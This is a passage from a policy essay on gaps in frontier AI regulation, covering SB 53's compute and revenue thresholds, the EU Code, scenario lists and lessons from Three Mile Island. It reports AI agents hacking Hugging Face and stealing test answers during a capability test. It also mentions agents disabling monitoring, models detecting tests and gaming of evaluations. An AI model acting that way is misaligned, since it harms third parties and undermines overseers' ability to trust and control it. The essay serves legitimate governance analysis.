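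Anthropic itself is almost certainly still subject to the act. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it releases the model. The word "most" also suggests that some of the 2026 models were above the threshold. Anthropic's annual revenue is far above $500 million, so it also has the heavier duties of a "large frontier developer".

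But SB 53 attaches its main duties to individual frontier models. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a large developer's framework has to apply to its frontier models, and the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before releasing a new one. It must also report critical safety incidents involving frontier models, while the act only encourages reports of incidents involving other models. The definition of catastrophic risk also refers to frontier models. SB 53 therefore required no risk assessment before release for most of the Claude models released in 2026, and would not have required a report if one of them had caused a death.

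Anthropic publishes risk reports under its own policy, so readers may lose little for now, but the public has no legal right to those reports. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, but Anthropic could probably drop a voluntary report on a model below the threshold without penalty.

The act requires a developer to add the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by leaving later training out of the count. If the original run took 6 × 10^25 operations and later training took 5 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. The act does not mention the computation used to train another model whose answers serve as training data. A developer might therefore train a smaller model on the answers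 of a very large one and keep the smaller model below the threshold, even though it had gained much of the larger one's ability.

Better methods can also quickly make a fixed threshold outdated. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a developer can match an older model with a tenth of the computation after about 25 months, or about 15 months if the gain is sixfold each year.

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, the same as the EU's. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. On the assumptions above, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would restore the law's original reach for only one or two years before legislators had to lower it again. In the EU, the Commission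 can designate smaller models itself without waiting for an amendment.

Under the act, when California's Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier model, it must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on computation is simpler and easier to apply before training than one based on tests of ability. But it is hard for outsiders to verify, because developers usually keep their computation figures secret, and even Anthropic has not published one for each model.

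Replacing computation with another measure of training would introduce other errors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers set common limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026) cites his comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, with o3, which had a worse loss of 0.902 but scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model. Kaplan would combine such measures with tests of finished models, including tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and with auditors inside the companies.

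SB 53's reporting threshold, as well as its computing threshold, was an obstacle to covering the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A California State Assembly committee analysis cites reports that two OpenAI models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July 2026. State officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 computing threshold, though he also said that Anthropic does not know how much computation other developers use.

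Lowering the figure would probably not have been enough, because a theft of test answers from another company's servers, like the Medicare breach, does not obviously fit the act's definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI has since asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models in training and testing for attempts to get past another organisation's security, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would address this type of incident, but if the definition of a frontier model stayed the same, the duty would still not apply to smaller models.

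### Developers outside the thresholds

SB 53 also has a revenue test. A developer needs a framework only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised the figure during the bill's passage to meet objections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The EU's systemic-risk duties have no revenue test. The table shows how the tests combine for models that a company releases in both California and the EU.

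| Computation and revenue | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26, $5 billion | Systemic-risk duties | Framework, risk summaries, incident reports |
| 3 × 10^26, $50 million | Systemic-risk duties | Basic transparency report and incident reports |
| 5 × 10^25, $5 billion | Systemic-risk duties | None for this model |
| 5 × 10^24, any revenue | None, unless the Commission designates it | None |

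Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a framework. A company whose sales passed $500 million in March would not become a large frontier developer until the following January. The test protects small businesses from paperwork, but few businesses that can afford 10^26 operations are small.

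Voluntary frameworks cover even fewer developers, because each applies only to the company that wrote it. That matters more if other companies can catch up quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is about six to seven months behind American AI, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models and adopt methods that others have already proved. OpenAI classed its Astra model as Critical for hacking in September 2026, so on that estimate a comparable Chinese model might appear around March or April 2027. If its developer published the weights, anyone with suitable computers could run it and remove its safeguards.

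Such a release could also weaken safeguards at developers that the rules do cover, because OpenAI and Google both allow themselves to take competitors' less protected models into account.

Attackers may not need the best model. The techniques that OpenAI's models used against Hugging Face were within reach of most skilled hackers, according to a Politico article that the California State Assembly analysis quotes. A weaker open model might therefore help with parts of a similar attack.

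A developer can close the account of a customer who misuses its model, but it cannot withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded. A law that covers only frontier models leaves crime committed with smaller open models to defenders and the police.

### Risks that nobody has described

Gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups have already been described in print, so a developer could readily add them to its list of risks. Risks that nobody has thought of are harder to cover, and Stelling and colleagues found that most developers have promised to do almost nothing to look for them. The developers' median score for identifying risks of any kind was 16%, and a company that copied the best existing practice would still have scored only 47%.

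For their criterion on unknown risks, the researchers look for open-ended red teaming, in which people try to find harmful uses or behaviour without starting from a fixed category. They consider it especially important for AI because abilities can improve unpredictably and some harms may be irreversible. Airlines and nuclear operators learned much of their safety practice from accidents, but an AI developer might not be able to learn from its first catastrophe.

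In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The risk was a familiar one, since governments have long feared codebreaking, but it fits awkwardly into the companies' lists of threats. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's thresholds mostly concern flaws in software and attacks on particular systems, rather than the mathematics on which many systems rely. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi concluded that AI will gain abilities in ways people were not considering, and that anyone who expects it to do only the things on a list is reasoning from a bad premise.

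The EU Code does the most of these documents to cover unlisted harms, because signatories must search for other systemic risks and reconsider their list after serious incidents and near misses. But they start the search from existing examples. SB 53 has no catch-all clause, so a developer that found a new catastrophic danger might have no duty under the act to deal with it unless the danger involved one of the three listed kinds of conduct.

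### Where other law applies

Some of these gaps matter less than they appear to, because laws beyond those on frontier AI also apply. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists California laws on companion chatbots, children, privacy, deepfakes, fraud, cybersecurity and workers, alongside the one on frontier models. Courts also apply older rules that don't mention AI.

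| Gap in the frontier rules | Other law that may apply | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries of individual chatbot users | Negligence and product liability; chatbot laws | Harm before the first successful claim |
| Crime with small or open models | Criminal law against the attacker | Attackers abroad or unidentified |
| Agents that hack without causing injury | General civil law against the developer | Early warning to regulators |
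| Harm from many developers' agents | Negligence, perhaps competition law | Cases where nobody acted unreasonably |
| Seizure of power | Criminal and constitutional law | Coups that succeed |
| Gradual disempowerment | Tax, labour and election law | Nearly all of it |

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case of other law filling a gap. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it liable for cyberattacks by its agents, Jefferson Public Radio reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* identifies the Hugging Face attacks as the subject of the suit. A company can thus be sued over an incident it had no duty to report under SB 53. But the suit came four months after the attack, too late to provide the prompt warning that a reporting rule is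 meant to give.

Existing law can also address chatbot deaths. Families of people who died have sued chatbot companies, and they don't have to prove that 50 people died in one incident. Liability would be less effective against the shortage in the hospital example, because a court might find that every developer and hospital had behaved reasonably. A rule requiring agents to share scarce supplies would address that case better than liability would.

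Coups are clearly illegal, but enforcing the law depends on institutions that the plotters are trying to overpower. Prosecutors can charge plotters who fail or are caught early, so prevention relies heavily on auditing models for hidden loyalties and on keeping any one person from controlling the best models. No law in California, New York or the EU specifically requires developers to do either.

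California may soon be able to halt dangerous models without naming the scenario so precisely. A state report published on 16 November proposes letting officials halt a model when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials might be able to use this power against a danger that nobody had listed, depending on how legislators define "catastrophic". It would not help against gradual disempowerment, because that threat never becomes imminent and does not come from any single model.

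## Whether rules should be written around named scenarios

Any list of scenarios leaves some harms out. People who favour lists can accept that and still argue that without one, developers wouldn't know what to test and regulators wouldn't know what to enforce. Critics answer that a list draws attention away from the dangers it omits, which can make them worse. American nuclear regulators built their rules around one chosen accident for decades, and their experience supports parts of both arguments.

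### What a list makes possible

Testers need a defined target because nobody can measure how dangerous a model is in general. They can measure, for example, whether people without scientific training do better at a laboratory task with the model than without it. If companies choose the same target, outsiders can begin to compare the companies. The Frontier Model Forum found that by May 2025, six companies had adopted slight variations on a single biological threshold, which concerned help for people with limited expertise.

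A defined target does not guarantee a clear result, though. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) admits that the company's thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Some dangers also appear when no one is testing for them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skill, not of whether they would attack a real company.

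Companies that face fines need to know what the law requires. If a statute banned "unsafe" models, a developer might learn what the word meant only by losing a case, and officials could apply it more strictly to companies they disliked. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from an advocacy group, says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models based on "unspecified criteria".

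But lawmakers often write rules without listing scenarios. Negligence law requires reasonable care without naming every accident that a careful person would prevent, and courts have supplied examples over many years. A list also gives less certainty than it seems to. Even with the list in California's SB 53, a developer has to guess what "material", "single incident" and "meaningful" oversight mean.

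Specialists are also scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop of 22 experts said very few people know both a dangerous field and how AI is developing. They also feared that the groups who model and test AI risks have too few resources to keep up with new risks. If a developer spread its specialists over fifty dangers, it might not understand any of them.

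This is a good reason to keep the list of fully tested scenarios short, but not to ignore the rest. The fiftieth specialist on biological weapons will probably find less than the first to look for unlisted dangers.

Lastly, safeguards for one scenario partly protect against others. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that a High rating in any of the framework's three tracked categories requires security controls, and that a High rating in biology or cybersecurity also requires protections against misuse. A company that guards its model against a would-be bioterrorist therefore also makes the model harder for a criminal gang to steal.

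Safeguards written for named scenarios also protect against similar dangers, but they protect least against the harms that least resemble those scenarios. For example, a filter on customers' questions would do nothing about an executive who uses obedient AI systems to seize power, or about institutions that slowly stop needing people.

These arguments support making developers test for certain named scenarios. But a closed definition like SB 53's also lets a developer ignore a grave danger it knows about because the danger isn't on the list, and the arguments don't support that.

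### How a list can mislead

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's five criteria put what can be measured ahead of what matters, since a risk is no smaller because nobody knows how to quantify it. He would have OpenAI define High and Critical levels even for dangers it cannot yet test for, judge those dangers on qualitative evidence, and treat a model as High if it suspects the model might be.

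The criteria exclude slow harms that people could later repair, and they can also lead people to misjudge which harms are reversible. A society could in principle undo the effects of an extremely persuasive AI system, but Mowshowitz points out that the people it had persuaded might not want to.

Mowshowitz also rejects the method's assumption that people can list the ways things might go wrong and block each one. That may work for a model that does only what its developers could foresee. It is much less likely to work against a system that knows more than they do, just as a chess player who prepares only for the moves they can think of will usually lose to a stronger opponent.

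OpenAI's first framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", which the company dropped in 2025. Mowshowitz considers this a mistake, because such a category lets a company prepare for dangers it can't yet identify. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* disagrees, arguing that the category never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. Both criticisms may be right. Nobody has to act on a category with no staff, budget or deadline, but OpenAI could have fixed that by assigning people to search for new dangers.

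Developers also have a reason to focus on the test result instead of reducing the danger. Suppose a company must add expensive safeguards once its model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly. It could train the model to do worse on such questions, but the model might still help someone who phrased a request differently. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried about the gaming of tests and about models that can tell when they are being tested.

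A company's own judgment is subject to the same pressure. Williams and Freund explain that the burden of crossing a high threshold gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it crossed, and that this incentive was one of the company's reasons for rewriting its policy.

LawAI, a legal research institute, uses the term "governance misspecification" for legal rules that rely on a proxy that fails. This can happen to any rule with serious consequences, including one that sets a numerical limit on risk, so the objection counts more against fixed, published tests than against naming scenarios. Using outside testers and changing the questions each year would reduce the problem while keeping the list of scenarios.

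Changing a list in a statute usually takes another statute. Anthropic revised its own policy at least four times between February and July 2026, faster than any legislature could. But the slow process also makes a statutory list harder to weaken. OpenAI cannot remove manipulation from the EU Code the way it could drop persuasion from its own framework.

People may also come to believe that anything not on the list is safe. The best evidence for this comes from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which severely damaged a reactor. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that people in the industry and its regulator equated meeting the regulations with being safe. They had also become so preoccupied with one kind of accident that they neglected others.

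### The large pipe break

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it can melt without cooling water. American regulators dealt with this by choosing a "design-basis accident" that every plant had to be able to survive. They looked for the worst equipment failure and concentrated on a sudden break in a huge pipe that carries the cooling water. They thought that if a plant could survive that, they need not worry about "less important" accidents. In the terms used earlier, this was a form of worst-case selection.

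The reasoning failed because a small leak differs from a large one in more than severity. A large break requires a response so fast that only automatic equipment can provide it, whereas a small leak can develop much more slowly, and its outcome may depend on whether people understand what is happening. Regulators who concentrated on the large break examined the machines far more carefully than the people.

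In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited the engineering professor Norman Rasmussen to estimate how likely a major accident was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the agency's leaders hoped to persuade the public that reactors were safe.

Rasmussen's team started with an initial fault, such as a leak, and traced what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. They then worked backwards from each system to the pumps, valves and power supplies whose failure could disable it. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to an accident gives the chance of it happening that way.

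An invented example shows why this could produce surprises. Suppose a pump fails to start 1 time in 100, and so does its backup. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a fire in shared wiring also disables both 1 time in 1,000, they both fail about 11 times in 10,000, eleven times as often. Adding more pumps on the same wiring would barely help.

Officials had long assumed that each reactor had about a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year. The draft study, published in August 1974, estimated the chance at one in 17,000. For the 72 reactors operating in the United States in 1979, that would mean a meltdown every 236 years on average instead of every 14,000. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and faults that disabled several systems at once, not from the accident regulators had chosen.

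The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC, did not act enough on this finding. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (September 1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues criticised the study's statistics and said the study greatly understated the uncertainty. But they also told the NRC that its research and regulation did not adequately reflect the importance of small leaks and human error.

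Six months later, a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators believed the valve had closed. The reactor kept losing water for over two hours, according to the President's Commission, and the operators did not keep the emergency cooling on. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor's steam system had warned that operators had made the same mistake in a similar accident, but nobody had given the Three Mile Island operators new instructions.

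This history only partly supports the critics of lists. The commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. So equipment designed for large breaks could also have handled a small leak, as the argument from overlapping safeguards predicts, but the operators' training did not transfer to small leaks in the same way.

*Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*, a separate statement by a member of the commission, also points out that people had analysed and predicted this type of accident beforehand. Choosing the wrong accident to focus on at the start did less harm than keeping the old priorities once better evidence was available.

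### What probabilities changed, and why AI is harder

Before the Reactor Safety Study, nuclear regulators asked what could go wrong and what the consequences would be. Probabilistic assessment made them also ask how likely each accident was. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the agency had disavowed the study's executive summary shortly before the Three Mile Island accident. After the accident, investigators called for more probabilistic assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for reviewing licences, designing reactors and deciding what to inspect.

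The change was slow and incomplete. The NRC says that many of its older rules "cannot be quickly replaced", so it has kept them in force while it develops new ones. A 1995 policy statement in the Federal Register described probabilistic methods as a complement to the older approach. In March 2026, the agency finished its first new framework for licensing reactors since 1989, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* notes that applicants can still choose the older rules. Those who use the new framework must carry out a probabilistic or other systematic risk assessment, but even this framework sets safety criteria for particular accidents. Nuclear regulators therefore still name scenarios, though they have a better way of choosing them than they did before Rasmussen's study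 half a century ago.

AI regulators could not simply copy the method, because it depends on records of how often things fail. Engineers in the 1970s had some data on pumps and valves, though they had never seen the accident they were studying. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains that early results were poor partly because data were scarce, and that operating experience then grew enormously.

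AI safeguards have no stable failure rate of this kind. Unlike a valve, they face attackers who look for the moment when a failure would do the most damage. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a good record with one model is weak evidence about the next. Medicine is another poor comparison. *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that the US drug regulator has an office to check the statistics in applications, while frontier AI has not generated data in the same way.

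Jackson and colleagues add that nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened and records of near misses are poor. Researchers also need to know how often attacks succeed without AI, but this is becoming harder to measure as attackers adopt AI in ways that are hard to see. Most risk models also treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step is probably good at the others. This correlation, like the shared wiring in the pump example, can make the true risk much higher than the calculated risk.

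Experts can disagree badly when they have little data, as they did in early estimates of nuclear risk. Around 1970, they argued about the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when it needed to. General Electric, which sold reactors, put it at less than one in 400 trillion, a figure that an AEC adviser called "nonsense". Wellock reports that experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000, at least 40 billion times as high.

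Part of the method works even without good numbers. Lewis and colleagues recommended using it to map the paths to an accident even where data were inadequate, as long as analysts stated the limits of their knowledge. They couldn't tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low, but his team had correctly identified small leaks and human error as important. Two models of AI risk might likewise disagree about the expected damage but agree on which precaution would help most, which is often all a regulator needs to know.

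AI developers could also keep records of small failures, such as an agent disabling monitoring or escaping from a test. These records would be the closest equivalent to the nuclear industry's records of faulty valves, but they would help regulators only if developers had to share them.

### Alternatives to a closed list

The main drawback of a residual clause, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, is uncertainty. This matters less if a company only has to assess a danger and report on it. Such a clause also does not make anyone look for unlisted harms.

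A numerical risk tolerance could cover every harm at once, because it limits the total risk whatever the cause. *Affirmative safety* (2024) cites the American requirement that the expected frequency of damage to a reactor's core be below one in 10,000 years. The cost is that nobody can verify such a limit by waiting. If the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in *N*, the chance of seeing none in 3*N* years is about

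(1 − 1/*N*)^(3*N*) ≈ 5%.

To be 95% confident that the risk of an accident is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, a regulator would need about 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, which would take 72 reactors more than 400 years. Regulators cannot pool observations this way for a worldwide AI catastrophe, because there is only one world to observe.

A developer would have to calculate the risk instead, by adding up the risks from the scenarios it had modelled. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe warned that this total may be only a lower bound, since it leaves out any scenario nobody modelled. A tolerance is therefore more useful for stopping a release than for approving one, because a lower bound above the limit would show that a model is too dangerous, but one below it would not show that the model is safe.

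A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A regulator could require developers to make a safety case that covers serious harm of any kind, so that they could not ignore a scenario because it was not on a list. General evidence can support part of this case. For example, a model that cannot act without constant human help is unlikely to take over a power grid on its own by any route, including one nobody has thought of. The advocacy group ARI complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law requires developers' safety practices to be adequate to the risks. A duty to make a safety case would address this complaint, although the EU Code already comes closer to such a duty than the American state laws do.

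The main drawback is that these arguments become weaker as models improve. Nobody can show that a highly capable model with hundreds of millions of users will cause no serious harm, so a regulator would have to reject every such model or accept poor arguments. Behavioural tests can't show this either, because a model might take a catastrophic action so rarely that it never does so in testing, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* warns. Jackson and colleagues would use risk models as evidence in safety cases, which again means starting from scenarios.

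Another proposal is for frontier AI laws to cover large developers instead of particular models or uses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the practical reason that developers constantly update and retrain their models, while the company remains. Such a law could cover everything a large developer builds, including powerful models below a computing threshold.

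But regulating the company determines only who has duties. Someone must still decide which harms the company has to consider, and smaller developers are not covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a law meant to discourage misuse of certain capabilities might do better to select developers by how their models perform in tests of those capabilities. Close supervision of a few companies also gives them many chances to influence the supervisor. Lawfare describes a plan, under consideration in the US government, for a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Critics mainly fear that the industry would capture the body or that the body would regulate too heavily.

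Legislators could also require developers to search for unlisted risks, as the EU Code does. The main drawback is that a regulator will struggle to tell a careful search from a token one. Jackson and colleagues find no objective test of when a set of scenarios is complete enough, but they describe a more systematic method from Wisakanto and colleagues, in which assessors go through a model's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from the model to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features of the model that would make them possible. A law could require developers to publish the dangers they found and rejected, with reasons, so that outsiders could see what was missing.

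A duty to search for dangers also needs a deadline for acting on the findings or explaining why no action is necessary. Before Three Mile Island, an engineer had warned about the mistake the operators later made, and Rasmussen's team had also found the danger, but the accident still happened.

The same applies to the list of harms in a law. California already reviews each year which developers and models SB 53 should cover, and the legislature could extend that review to the definition of catastrophic risk. The main drawbacks are that each review would give companies a new chance to lobby for removing a harm, and that legislators could ignore the advice. To limit these problems, the law could require published evidence before anyone removes a harm, and a public response to each recommendation by a deadline.

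Reviewing the list requires almost nothing of developers until someone adds a harm, and it works for dangers that researchers have already described, such as AI-enabled coups. It would also have worked for the small leak, which a published government study described more than three years before Three Mile Island. For dangers that nobody has described, regulators would still have to rely on developers' searches and on reports of things going wrong.
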